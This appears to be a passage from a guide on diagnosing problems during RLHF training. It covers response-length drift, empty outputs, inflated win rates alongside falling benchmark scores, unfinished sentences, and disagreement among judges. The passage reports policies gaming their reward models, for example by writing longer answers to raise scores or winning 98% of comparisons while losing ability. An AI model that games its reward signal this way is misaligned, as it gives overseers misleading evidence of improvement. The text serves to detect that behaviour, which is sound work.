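| More responses stop mid-sentence | Further training is damaging the policy | The training examples often omit the final full stop |
| Judges from different model families disagree | The policy has learned one family's tastes | The responses are close in quality |

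A change in response length during training can warn of a problem with the reward model. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang and colleagues trained the same policy with reward models of different sizes. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy tended to raise its score by writing more. Response lengths were much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter one. Shrinking responses can be a warning too. In the run where Oh and colleagues' policy ended up writing nothing, the average response length had already halved by step 100, and 10 of 16 sampled responses were empty by step 200.

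A high win rate is more worrying when the policy's ability falls. In another of Oh and colleagues' harmlessness tests, DeBERTa rated a small Qwen policy above its starting version in 98% of comparisons, but the policy's accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 5.3 points. A moderate loss of ability can still accompany real improvement. One of Lai and colleagues' policies gained 11.5 points on a test of everyday requests and lost 9.3 on competition mathematics. Human grading is needed to tell whether a gain is real.

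Unfinished sentences are easy to track but are not a reliable sign that a model is getting worse. In Banerjee and colleagues' experiment, a Llama model's rate of unfinished sentences on summaries rose from 1.6% to 8.1% as its win rate declined. However, models trained on human summaries, which often lack a final full stop, did not lose more often when their outputs ended mid-sentence. Banerjee and colleagues therefore treat a sharp rise as a reason to run a full evaluation, but don't take a flat rate as proof that further training is safe.

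Disagreement between judges from different model families is useful mainly for choosing which pairs people should read. If a Qwen judge prefers the new policy in 75% of comparisons and a GPT judge in 55%, the pairs on which they differ are the best place to look for a learned habit. The team should also give people a random sample of the pairs on which the judges agree, because a preference both judges share will appear only there.
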